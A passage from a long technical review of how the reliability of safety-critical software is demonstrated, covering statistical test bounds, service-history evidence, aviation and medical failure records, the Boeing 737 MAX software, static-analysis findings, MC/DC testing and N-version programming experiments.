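| Level | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence | Clean hours, 95% confidence | Clean hours, 99% confidence | 1,000 copies running non-stop, 95% confidence |
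|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340 years |

Every entry is 3 or 4.6 divided by the strictest failure rate in the level's band. At SIL 3, for example, the band for demands runs from one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and 3 divided by one in 10,000 is 30,000. The copy of the table in Daniels and Tudor gives 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99 per cent, which is a misprint for 4.6 million. (The higher confidence can't need fewer hours than the lower one.)

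Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, instead divide by the most lenient rate in each band, so their figures are ten times smaller. For the press's cut-off, Annex D would require 30,000 runaways handled without a failure and Ladkin and Littlewood's table 3,000, while the risk calculation for that press gives 6,000. An engineer who knows the actual target would do better to use it than either table.

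Few developers seem to have collected this kind of evidence properly. Ladkin and Littlewood believe that the failure rate IEC 61508 sets for a safety function also applies to its software, and that demonstrating it should be routine, but they knew of very few cases in which anyone had demonstrated it adequately to an assessor. Even a modest target was hard to demonstrate for the shutdown software at the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands, and demonstrating that with 99 per cent confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure. According to Littlewood, the tests in the licensing evidence were extensive but did not represent the demands the reactor would make, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. The experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported a rate of one in 1,000, which turned out to be enough for the plant's safety case.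 Engineers ran proper statistical tests after the licence had been granted.

### Does the arithmetic describe software?

The reasoning so far assumes that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate. Littlewood, like Thomas, argues that software failures do arrive at random, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next occur.

That argument shows that a failure rate makes sense, but not that past hours are a good guide to it. Ladkin and Littlewood allow the formula only under strict conditions. The program's response must depend only on its current input, not on anything stored from earlier ones. Future inputs must come from a distribution identical, not just similar, to that of the inputs in the record. The chance of failure must stay constant over time, and somebody must have noticed and logged every failure.

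Daniels and Tudor think that hardly any real software qualifies. In their best-known example, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter holds numbers up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, which in this program causes a wrong output. The program runs correctly 65,535 times. A tester could then use the 3/t formula to say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than once in 22,000 runs, and the formula from Littlewood and Strigini puts the chance of failure on the next run at one in 65,536. But the next run is certain to fail. The example breaks the assumption that runs are independent, because the counter carries information from one run to the next.

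Their other example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. A fresh copy started that morning would also have failed, so stored state was not the cause. The date is one of the program's inputs, and the test period contained no leap day. This violates the assumption that the test covered the same conditions as later use, in the same proportions.

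In both examples, the bound from testing a single copy holds as a long-run average. Over many years, the leap-day program starts to fail once every 35,064 hours, and the test supported a bound of one failure every 11,700 hours. But the bound can't predict whether the program will fail tomorrow, and it is much worse for a fleet. If 1,000 copies had run over the same four years, they would have logged 35 million hours without failure, which supports a bound of one failure per copy every 11.7 million hours. All 1,000 would then have failed on the same day. Similarly, if 1,000 copies of the counter program each run 60,000 times without failure, the tester has 60 million clean runs, but every copy fails within its next 6,000 runs.

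Daniels and Tudor make the same point in general terms. A million copies of a program running for an hour each are statistically equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, but they give no confidence that the program will last for two hours. This matters because running many copies at once is the only way to collect millions of hours. Better test design can help. Testers can set the clock to a leap day or start the counter near its limit, and a competent tester would try both. But testers have to think of such conditions first, and the reason for running the hours was to find faults that nobody had thought of.

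Another objection is that defects cluster. In a library of numerical software that Daniels and Tudor cite, about 80 per cent of the components had no known defect, so a component that has failed once is more likely than the others to contain another fault. This is a fair criticism of growth models that treat each repair as an improvement. It matters little for a record with no failures, because the 3/t formula treats the program as a whole and stops applying at the first failure.

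Version changes matter more, although the two camps hardly differ on them. Littlewood restarts the count of operating hours after a repair. Daniels and Tudor do too, and they also restart it after any other change, including new hardware, unless the developer can show that the old data still apply. This severely limits the evidence available for products that receive regular updates. If 10,000 copies run continuously and the maker replaces the software every month, each version collects about 7.3 million hours, and the lowest failure rate it could ever support is 4 × 10^-7 per hour.

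The real disagreement is therefore over how much software meets the conditions. Daniels and Tudor accept that the formula may hold for a simple interlock with no stored state. Ladkin and Littlewood think it holds for a much larger class of software. For example, a program that detects a rapid temperature rise has to store earlier readings, but an engineer can split it into a part that calculates the rise and a part that reacts to it, and the second part needs no memory. Many reactor protection systems also return to the same starting state after each demand, so one demand can't affect the next. The press's cut-off would meet the conditions on either view, provided it resets itself every time. The tailplane program probably wouldn't, and it needs more hours than anyone could collect in any case.

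Daniels and Tudor still draw some inferences from experience. They argue that nearly 30 years of airline service show that DO-178B's objectives are sufficient, a claim that depends on how often such software has failed. That record covers many different programs, most of which changed over time, as did their environments. The argument may be reasonable, but it is a looser version of the kind they reject when it is used to support a numerical failure rate.

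### Software with a record but no paperwork

The dispute has commercial consequences because a lot of useful software was never developed to any safety standard. A manufacturer that wants to use an ordinary operating system, for example, can't reconstruct the system's development records and may point to its years of operation instead. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a client wants to run a continuous SIL 3 function on an operating system and has logs showing around 100 million hours without a failure of that function. That is more than three times what Ladkin and Littlewood would require at 95 per cent confidence, but only a third of what Annex D requires.

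Ladkin and Littlewood still reject the claim. An operating system accumulates stored data from the moment it starts, so its failures in one hour are not independent of what happened in the hour before. The only plausible independent trial is a whole session, from start-up to shutdown, with everything that reached the system in between counted as one input. Almost no session in the log will have occurred twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that, for the claim to hold, the future use would have to contain exactly the logged sessions, and they say it is a mystery to them how anyone could show this.

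This goes further than the mathematics requires. Future sessions need only come from the same population as past ones, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview the same voters again. The client's real difficulty is showing that they do, since the logged sessions came from other products doing other jobs. There would also be far fewer sessions than hours. If each session lasted 100 hours, the client's 100 million hours would be only a million trials. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that Annex D nonetheless calls its approach "particularly appropriate" for qualifying operating systems. He wants the annex changed or replaced, because it contains less than a basic statistics course and doesn't explain the conditions well enough for non-specialists.

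Hidden dependencies can also make a good service record misleading. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops performing its safety function. The maker's records would normally exclude time spent in that mode. If the new product occasionally produces the same combination, the software will fail in use despite a spotless history. In another case, a developer told assessors, apparently in good faith, that its software did not use satellite navigation signals and had been designed not to. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working. A service record gathered where the signal was good would not have revealed this dependency.

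Aviation has been working on guidance for this situation. RTCA's management committee asked for outlines on how to use service history and commercial off-the-shelf or open-source software with DO-178C. RTCA's committee SC-240, formed in 2020, took on the work, and RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up Working Group 117 to produce equivalent documents.

The two topics have since been separated. By June 2024, the committee had narrowed its scope to a supplement for use with DO-178C and DO-278A, the equivalent standard for ground-based air traffic systems, according to RTCA's *SC 240 TOR Rev 5* (2024). A status report from the FAA (2025) still listed the planned document, DO-395, as covering "COTS, Open Source and Service History". A year later, the FAA (2026) gave a title that covered only commercial and open-source software. EUROCAE had already dropped service history from the title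 of the European draft, ED-337, when it invited comments in its *Open Consultation for ED-337*, which closed in March 2025.

EUROCAE is drafting a separate "Report on Product Service History", which *WG-117 SG-2* lists with a target date of June 2027. ED-337 was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE still listed it as a draft that August. The FAA intends to recognise DO-395 through a new edition of its advisory circular on airborne software, but had not done so by June 2026. For now, an applicant who wants credit for a program's service history has to persuade the regulator case by case under DO-178C, which doesn't specify how many hours would be enough.

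## How often does safety-critical software fail in service?

An applicant who wants credit for a program's service history has to show how often the program has failed and how many hours it has run. Hardly anyone has published both numbers for safety-critical software. Researchers have instead counted regulators' orders, product recalls and defects in code, none of which converts easily into a failure rate.

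### Aviation records

The closest thing to a measured rate for aircraft software is thirty years old. Shooman (1996), in *Avionics software problem occurrence rates*, searched two FAA databases for problems caused by software. One held airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft or equipment. The other held service difficulty reports, which describe malfunctions that operators and mechanics find. The figures here come from the paper's abstract, as quoted by Ellims (2024) in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Across six sets of data, software problems occurred on average 0.15 times per million operating hours, or 1.5 × 10^-7 per hour. For the rest of the avionics, which had no directives to count, the abstract gives a rate below 0.02 per million hours.

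One airworthiness directive can cover any number of failures, so a count of directives doesn't measure how often software fails. In 2007 the FAA issued a directive about a software error in Honeywell flight management systems that could make an aircraft's computed position jump without warning. AIN's *AD Affects Honeywell NZ-2000s* (2007) put the number of affected business jets at 234. If each had flown 400 hours a year for ten years, one directive in 936,000 hours would be a rate of about one per million hours, whether the position had jumped once or five hundred times. The count could also overstate the danger, since a crew that notices a jump can navigate by other means. And if Shooman's six data sets were the ones in which something had gone wrong, as the abstract suggests, their average is too high for avionics in general.

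Rushby reached a similar figure by a rougher method. He knew of several incidents involving aircraft software, and one accident with serious injuries. He judged that the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours, so the failure rate of recent aircraft software might be around 10^-7 per hour "or worse". That is a hundred times the 10^-9 limit, but the limit applies to catastrophes, and nearly all of his cases ended safely. His figure and Shooman's only weakly support each other, because the two men counted different things and Rushby had no record of the hours.

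An older report to the FAA, Hogle and Blythe's *Digital Systems Technical Analysis* (1982), had better access to airline records but couldn't separate software failures from others. Airlines and manufacturers supplied its reliability data on digital avionics. Airlines could generally expect a unit to run for more than 2,000 hours before mechanics removed it, and only about half of the removed units had failed. That is roughly one confirmed failure per 4,000 hours from all causes, and most of these failures did not endanger the aircraft. Hogle and Blythe suggested a standard database that would include the cause of each failure.

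### Defects in the code

Developers can count defects in a program without waiting for it to fail. According to Ladkin, he and three other specialists agreed in 2004 that good practice leaves less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code.

| Software | Defects per thousand lines | What the lines include | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C programs written to Les Hatton's "Safer C" rules | 0.24 | Executable lines only | Hatton |
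| SHOLIS, which advises on helicopter landings on ships (1997) | 0.22 | All 27,000 source lines, with comments | Praxis, the developer |
| Security software for the Mondex smart card (1999) | 0.04 | All 100,000 source lines, with comments | Praxis, the developer |

These densities imply about six defects in SHOLIS and four in the Mondex software. The developers reported the densities for their own software and could count only defects that somebody had found.

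A defect count is a poor guide to a failure rate, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. If each of four faults caused a failure once in 5,000 years of running, like the rarest third in the IBM data, the program would fail about 9 × 10^-8 times per hour. If each caused one every 1,000 hours, the program would fail 4 × 10^-3 times per hour, more than 40,000 times as often. Ladkin used the defect densities only to ask how anyone could have the strong starting confidence that Littlewood and Strigini's calculation requires when the best developers still leave a fault in every few thousand lines.

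### Recalls of medical devices

The National Research Council committee cited a study in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls (7.7 per cent) between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of the 242, developers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software. That supports Littlewood's rule of treating a repaired program as a new one.

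Software accounted for a much larger share of recalled heart implants. Between 1990 and 2000, manufacturers recalled more than 200,000 pacemakers and implantable defibrillators because of software, 41 per cent of all such devices recalled. This is a share of devices, whereas the 7.7 per cent is a share of recalls. A software recall tends to be large because every copy of the software has the same fault.

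Neither figure can be turned into a failure rate, because a recall shows that the maker found a defect but not how many patients it affected or how many hours the devices had run. American car recalls have the same limitation, since manufacturers report how many vehicles may have a defect but not how long people have driven them. Reports of individual failures were also incomplete. The committee cited a 1986 General Accounting Office study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, which found that only 1 per cent had been reported to the FDA.

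In 2007 the committee concluded that software engineering suffers from a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often and how badly software fails, whether development methods work, and what certification achieves. It called claims of extraordinary dependability "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible" when they rest only on following a process. It asked for systematic data collection and more openness.

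Later writers have described a similar gap. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, published 22 years after that edition of the standard, Daniels (2014) knew of no public evidence on the defect rate of Level A software, or on any difference between the five levels. One published analysis did compare two of the levels, but it examined code from a military transport aircraft, not failures. The ideal study would use service records, but Daniels doubted that industry would release them or that they even existed.

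### Half a million accidents a year

Because direct data are so scarce, researchers have tried to learn from the absence of accidents. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) first estimated that testing can't demonstrate a failure rate below about 10^-4 to 10^-5 per hour, because realistic tests are hard to run. These tests usually end without a failure, so they don't show what fraction of failures would be dangerous, and a cautious assessor has to assume that all of them would be.

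Bishop then supposed that an aircraft has 100 critical systems, each with a dangerous failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, and that the world's jet airliners fly 50 million hours a year. If every dangerous failure caused a crash, there would be 10^-4 × 100 × 50,000,000 = 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents, from all causes including pilot error, was about 40.

The comparison shows that a limit derived from testing is a very poor forecast of accidents. The limit was too high by a factor of at least 12,500, so real avionics must perform much better than tests alone can establish. The comparison doesn't show that the software fails as rarely as 10^-9 per hour, because backup systems and pilots also keep failures from becoming crashes. Bishop thought that diverse backups might cut the danger by a factor of a hundred at most, and pilots under stress by another factor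 of ten.

Applying that factor of 1,000 reduces the forecast to 500 accidents a year, or to 50 if the software is at the better end of the range that tests can demonstrate. Fifty is close to the real total, so the software must be better still, but perhaps not by much. At a dangerous failure rate of 10^-7 per hour, the same calculation gives 500 dangerous failures a year and one crash every two years. Such a crash rate would be hard to detect among 40 accidents a year, although people ought to notice 500 dangerous failures. The accident total is therefore compatible with software that is a hundred times worse than the usual target. Bishop also gave much of the credit to repairs, since engineers can remove a fault from the whole fleet after its first failure.

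The comparison also averages over every system on every type of airliner, so a fleet total of 40 could hide one very bad program on a new type that has flown few hours.

### Has certified software ever crashed an airliner?

Supporters of the aviation approach usually cite the accident record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels said much the same in 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and called the result "comforting and surprising". Daniels and Tudor made a narrower claim in 2022, that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly.

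The narrower wording matters because of the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tailplane to improve handling in some conditions. It relied on one sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after a reset. The FAA's review of the design listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and how much control MCAS had over the tailplane as separate safety issues. In November 2020, an FAA airworthiness directive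 required new flight control software before the aircraft type could return to service.

Daniels found no evidence that the MCAS program had broken its requirements. In *Correctness by Construction*, a 2020 thread on the same mailing list, he wrote that the requirements themselves specified unsafe behaviour. The engineers seem to have considered what would happen if MCAS activated once, but not if it kept activating until the tailplane reached its limit. Ladkin agreed in the same thread that more software testing wouldn't have found the problem.

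Ladkin was more critical of how Boeing had set the software's level. Citing the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, he wrote that Boeing knew in 2016 of a hazardous event involving MCAS but used "statistical credit" to class it as major, which made the software Level C instead of Level B. Another message in the thread, citing the congressional investigation, said that Boeing had changed the conditions that activate MCAS without revisiting the hazard analysis. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee that ran the investigation also blamed Boeing for wrongly expecting pilots who knew little about MCAS to overcome a malfunction.

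The software developers may also have been at fault. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) describes four possible flaws in how Boeing developed the software. These are hypotheses, because Bergstra and Burgess were outsiders working from public statements. Even so, a software team given a requirement to act repeatedly on data from one sensor could have questioned it.

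Whether certified software has crashed an airliner therefore depends on whether a bad requirement counts as a software failure. If it doesn't, software failure has still not caused a crash. If it does, as it did for the oven whose programmer never thought about the clock, software failures led to both MAX crashes and contributed to others. Daniels and Tudor give two earlier examples in which the software of an Airbus A320 worked as specified. At Warsaw in 1993, the software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, and the aircraft ran off the runway. At São Paulo in 2007, the pilot left one thrust lever out of position, and a requirement concerning both levers kept the reversers from deploying.

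The narrow definition is reasonable for judging DO-178C, which leaves hazards to a separate safety process, but it excludes almost everything that goes wrong. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. A claim that leaves out bad requirements therefore mostly covers failures that hardly ever happen. Their rarity may be to DO-178C's credit, but passengers are still exposed to the failures the claim leaves out.

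The choice of definition has little effect on the average for all airliners but a large effect on the rate for the MAX. If aircraft with software certified to DO-178B or its successor have flown a billion hours, a round figure, the 95 per cent upper bound is 3 × 10^-9 per flight hour for the whole aircraft with no crashes due to software, and about 6 × 10^-9 with two. If the MAX had flown a million hours before regulators grounded it (an assumed figure), two crashes would be a rate of 2 × 10^-6 per hour, two thousand times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. The low average for the industry therefore did not show that the next type to enter service would be safe.

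Other cases don't fit either definition well. A Korean Air Boeing 747 crashed in Guam in 1997 after somebody had misconfigured a ground-based altitude warning system. The National Research Council committee thought that the system would almost certainly have prevented the crash if it had been configured correctly.

In October 2025, an A320 pitched down without a command, injuring passengers. Late the next month, Airbus told airlines to change the flight-control software, or in some cases the computer, on thousands of A320-family aircraft, and EASA made the instruction mandatory. For most of the aircraft, the fix was to return to an earlier version of the software. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, but that explanation did not come from a completed accident investigation.

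The A320 case doesn't contradict the claim about crashes, because nobody died, but it shows how hard it is to put a failure in one category. Radiation is a random physical cause, but the software version apparently determined whether the aircraft could tolerate it. An engineer could reasonably record the event as a hardware failure, a software failure or a missing requirement. Ladkin had already asked in 2005 whether a program would still work after an alpha particle flipped a bit in the memory that stored it.

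### Why there are so few data

Some of the data exist, but their owners keep them private. Rushby notes that avionics companies don't publish their internal records, so outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident and investigators report on it. The Flight Safety Foundation studied whether existing records could reveal airworthiness problems before accidents happen. It named proprietary information and competition between companies as obstacles, and found that organisations store their data in formats that are hard to combine. Hogle and Blythe had that last problem in 1982, when airlines and avionics makers reported reliability in different ways.

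Even a company willing to publish its software failures may not know how many hours the software ran. Airlines log each aircraft's flight hours, but calculating a software failure rate requires the hours for one version of one program. Hogle and Blythe observed that users generally can't tell when a supplier has changed the software in a unit. An airline with accurate logs could therefore still not know how many flight hours belong to the version that failed.

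The people who deal with a failure may also not know that software caused it. In the thread where Ellims quoted Shooman's figures, Derek Jones, who studies the evidence behind software engineering, asked whether staff have a box to tick for a possible software failure. If nobody collects that information, he wrote, the software failure rate will appear to be zero. Ellims replied that aviation has a fairly robust system for reporting incidents. Operators do have to report events such as a flight control malfunction, but reporting the event doesn't identify its cause. In Hogle and Blythe's data, half of the units that mechanics removed had no confirmed failure. Some of them may have had nothing wrong, while others may have had a software fault triggered only by an unusual input that a test bench wouldn't supply.

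The cause of a failure can be disputed even when the fault is known. In September 2004, controllers at the Los Angeles air traffic centre lost voice contact with the aircraft they were directing, and aircraft came too close together at least five times. A countdown timer in the software had reached zero and shut the system down. The FAA already knew about the bug and was distributing a patch. In the meantime, it had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but they missed a restart. The backup then failed within a minute of starting. Anyone recording this failure in a database with one field for the cause would have to choose between the software, the missed restart and the backup.

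Repairs shorten whatever service record exists. Honeywell expected to have new software in all 234 business jets by the end of 2007, less than a year after the directive. The hours on the old version would then be evidence about a program nobody was using. Likewise, the two MAX crashes are evidence about software that the FAA has since made Boeing replace.

Any database would contain few of the most dangerous failures. The illustrative fleet of 5,000 aircraft flies 15 million hours a year, so a failure condition at the catastrophic limit of 10^-9 per hour would occur about once in 67 years. The reliability of reactor protection software is even harder to measure in service. If a reactor needed the software once a year, showing the failure probability of one in a thousand demands claimed for Sizewell B, at 95 per cent confidence, would take 3,000 years without a failure, or 30 years with a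 hundred identical reactors.

Less severe failure conditions are allowed to occur more often. In the same fleet, a major failure condition at its limit of 10^-5 per hour would occur about 150 times a year, and a hazardous one at its limit of 10^-7 about three times every two years. Airlines and manufacturers could measure the rate of major failure conditions within months if they pooled their records and agreed on what counts as a software failure.

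## Do the methods that standards require reduce failures?

Without pooled service records, nobody can compare the failure rates of programs built by different methods. Researchers have therefore tested only indirectly whether rigour lowers failure rates, mostly by counting defects in code or by having students write programs.

### Level A and Level B on the C-130J

Around 1996, engineers checked the most critical software of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, using static analysis, which examines code without running it. An analyst might look for variables that a program reads before they are set, or compare what each path through the code calculates with what the specification requires. German and Mooney (2001) drew lessons from work of this kind in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*. Andy German, of the British defence company QinetiQ, then published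 figures in CrossTalk (2003), a US defence software journal, for programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines, including ones that controlled the engines and the anti-skid brakes.

| Language | Worst program (anomalies per thousand lines) | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
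| PLM | | 20 | |
| Lucol | | 12.5 | |
| SPARK | | 4 | |

SPARK is a restricted form of Ada designed so that tools can prove properties of the code. German reported that about 1 per cent of all the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held in every language, average Ada code had one safety-relevant anomaly per 4,000 lines, and SPARK code had one per 25,000. He estimated that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical software, which would contain about 125 such anomalies at the Ada average. Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, relayed examples from German, including warnings that the software never sent and a process that did not disengage when it should have.

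German also compared Level A and Level B software and found no significant difference in anomaly rates, though he gave no separate figures for the two. Of the two, only Level A requires MC/DC testing, so he concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies for static analysis to find. Thomas took the result further, telling a safety conference that the practices required at higher levels had not affected the defect rate. He used this in arguing that industry should abandon SILs.

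Daniels, who had led one of the analysis teams at Lloyd's Register, disputed the comparison in a mailing-list thread, *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019). Lloyd's Register examined about half of the software, and a firm called Aerosystems examined the rest. Daniels explained that the teams had worked in parallel with the developers, and that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The teams also logged every kind of anomaly, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

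He had analysed the worst C program, the one with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match its design. He heard later that the supplier had never built safety-critical software before and had hired a single contractor to write it. The Designated Engineering Representative rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

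Daniels conceded, when asked whether he meant all of the code, that some of it might have completed verification. His account is one participant's memory of events more than twenty years earlier, and in 2014 he had quoted German's finding on the two levels without objecting to it. But it's hard to believe that a program with an anomaly every two lines had passed a full set of reviews and tests. Thomas wrote that if the data were as poor as Daniels said, the article had "certainly misled me".

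If Daniels is right, German's comparison did not test what Level A adds. Level A adds almost nothing but verification, so code that has not yet been verified should have about as many anomalies at either level. The comparison does suggest that developers who knew their software was Level A did not write noticeably cleaner code to begin with. Levels A and B are also similar, so even a fair comparison might have needed a great many programs to detect a difference. Level D code would have made a better contrast, but the teams analysed only Levels A and B to save money.

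Daniels accepts the differences between languages. Ada programs had fewer anomalies than C programs on average, the single SPARK program had fewer still, and automatically generated code did better than handwritten code. Most of the programs were at a similarly early stage, so their unfinished verification affects this comparison less. But the effect of the language is hard to separate from that of the people using it. The SPARK program was the mission computer, and a team from Praxis, the specialist firm behind SHOLIS, had worked on it. The program at the other end of the table was written by a lone contractor whose employer was new to the field. Good languages may help, but some of the gap between 4 and 500 presumably comes from who wrote the code.

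Some other evidence supports the strictest methods. In the mailing-list thread *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), Derek Jones called the idea that following a process leads to reliable code a "belief". Another contributor pointed to Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines that developers built with the US National Security Agency to try to produce software without bugs. As he remembered it, people later found two bugs, or 0.2 per thousand lines. This is close to the rate for SHOLIS, but nobody built a second Tokeneer by ordinary methods for comparison.

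### What MC/DC can catch

A small example shows how MC/DC can catch an error that weaker test requirements miss. Suppose the tailplane programmer should have written "if there is no command *and* the motor is turning, cut the power", but wrote "or" instead of "and". One test with both conditions true satisfies Level C, and both the correct and the faulty program cut the power. For Level B, the tester adds a case in which the power stays on. If the tester picks a motor that has a command and is not turning, both programs leave the power on. The Level A tests include a case in which only one condition is true, and there the faulty program cuts the power when it shouldn't. MC/DC is also practical for larger decisions, since one with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations but can need as few as eleven tests.

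MC/DC exercises only the conditions in the code. If the program should also have checked that the speed sensor was working, but neither the requirements nor the programmer included that check, every test can still pass. Rushby traced essentially all failures of flight software to improper requirements, which suggests that MC/DC protects mainly against a kind of mistake that seldom reaches service. It is an empirical question whether MC/DC keeps those mistakes out of service or whether earlier reviews and tests would have caught them anyway.

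There is little public evidence on whether the methods that standards require reduce failures. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway described a 2014 workshop they had organised on whether software standards work. They reported differing opinions and little public data about MC/DC testing. They also thought definitive evidence was rarely available for most individual techniques.

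### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Researchers have studied design diversity more thoroughly, because students can write many versions of one program. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working from the same specification, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read simulated radar reflections, check them against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

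Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Every student got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

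The test of independence uses only these individual failure rates. If version i fails with probability p_i, and the versions fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is P0 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_27). The chance that exactly one fails, P1, is the sum of P0·p_i/(1 − p_i) over all versions. The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P0 − P1. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 126 joint failures, a figure that Knight and Leveson did not state but that follows from their test statistic. They observed 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of the inputs eight versions failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

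The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that it can also be 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and all the shared faults they had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

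Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experiment had limits. It covered one application, the programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. But the specification was unusually clean, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Real teams often share a flawed specification as well, and separate programmers can't correct for that. Knight and Leveson concluded only that diversity may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They kept to this position when supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. According to Daniels and Tudor, Knight and Leveson wrote in 1990 that claims of ultra-high reliability from diversity were still "unproven hypotheses".

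### How much diversity gains

Using the same data, Hatton estimated in 1997 that three voting versions give a five- to ninefold gain. He argued for diversity partly on this basis, because no known method improves a single version that much, and concluded that a developer with money to spend should buy more versions.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested whether this would hold in general. They averaged over every possible trio of versions from the Knight and Leveson experiment, then removed the worst versions one by one to imitate a better development process. They repeated the averaging, without removals, on data from an experiment that Eckhardt and others published in 1991. In that experiment, 20 versions each ran on about 900,000 inputs while simulated sensors failed in different ways.

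| Versions | Failure probability, one version | Failure probability, majority of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 | 7.0 × 10^-4 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 19 times |
| The same, without the 4 worst | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 2.6 × 10^-5 | 7 times |
| The same, without the 15 worst | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-7 | 92 times |
| Eckhardt, condition with the fewest failures | 3.8 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-5 | 2 times |
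| Eckhardt, condition with the largest gain | 6.4 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 64 times |
| Eckhardt, condition with the most failures | 2.9 × 10^-2 | 2.4 × 10^-3 | 12 times |

If the 27 versions had failed independently, the gain in the top row would have been about 640 times. As the versions improve, the gain mostly grows in the Knight and Leveson data, as Hatton expected, but tends to shrink in the Eckhardt data. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which will happen on a given project, and called Hatton's general claim "not trustworthy". They accepted that neither experiment was meant to answer this question. The gain of 92 also rests on very few joint failures, because the twelve remaining versions hardly ever failed.

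Gains of 2 to 92 times are useful, and a developer of the press's cut-off might welcome any of them, but they are far too small for the tailplane program. Even if 100 copies of that program ran for a year without failure, the evidence would only support a failure rate roughly 3,400 times higher than the program is allowed.

Diversity may be more useful when a system only has to detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson described the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, which run two different programs side by side. If the programs disagree by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew can still land safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. Such systems are in danger only when both programs make the same mistake at the same time. But some products, such as an airliner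 in flight, can't simply stop when a fault is detected, so not every product has a safe state to fall back on.

Cost was always a major objection to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how language models have made extra versions much cheaper, so people have started to experiment with many versions of one specification. A researcher could use the Knight and Leveson design to measure whether programs written by different models share fewer mistakes than programs written by a single model, but would still need an independent and reliable source of correct answers.

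### Requirements that nobody had validated

Fenton and Neil came across more than 250 standards for software engineering, but found no evidence in the literature or in their own small studies of company standards that any of them was effective. They were more worried that most standards were too vague for anyone ever to find out. The draft of IEC 61508, for example, required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable". Two assessors could disagree about whether a program met that requirement, and neither could prove the other wrong.

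Fenton and Neil compared the British defence standard Def Stan 00-55 with the British standard for pushchairs:

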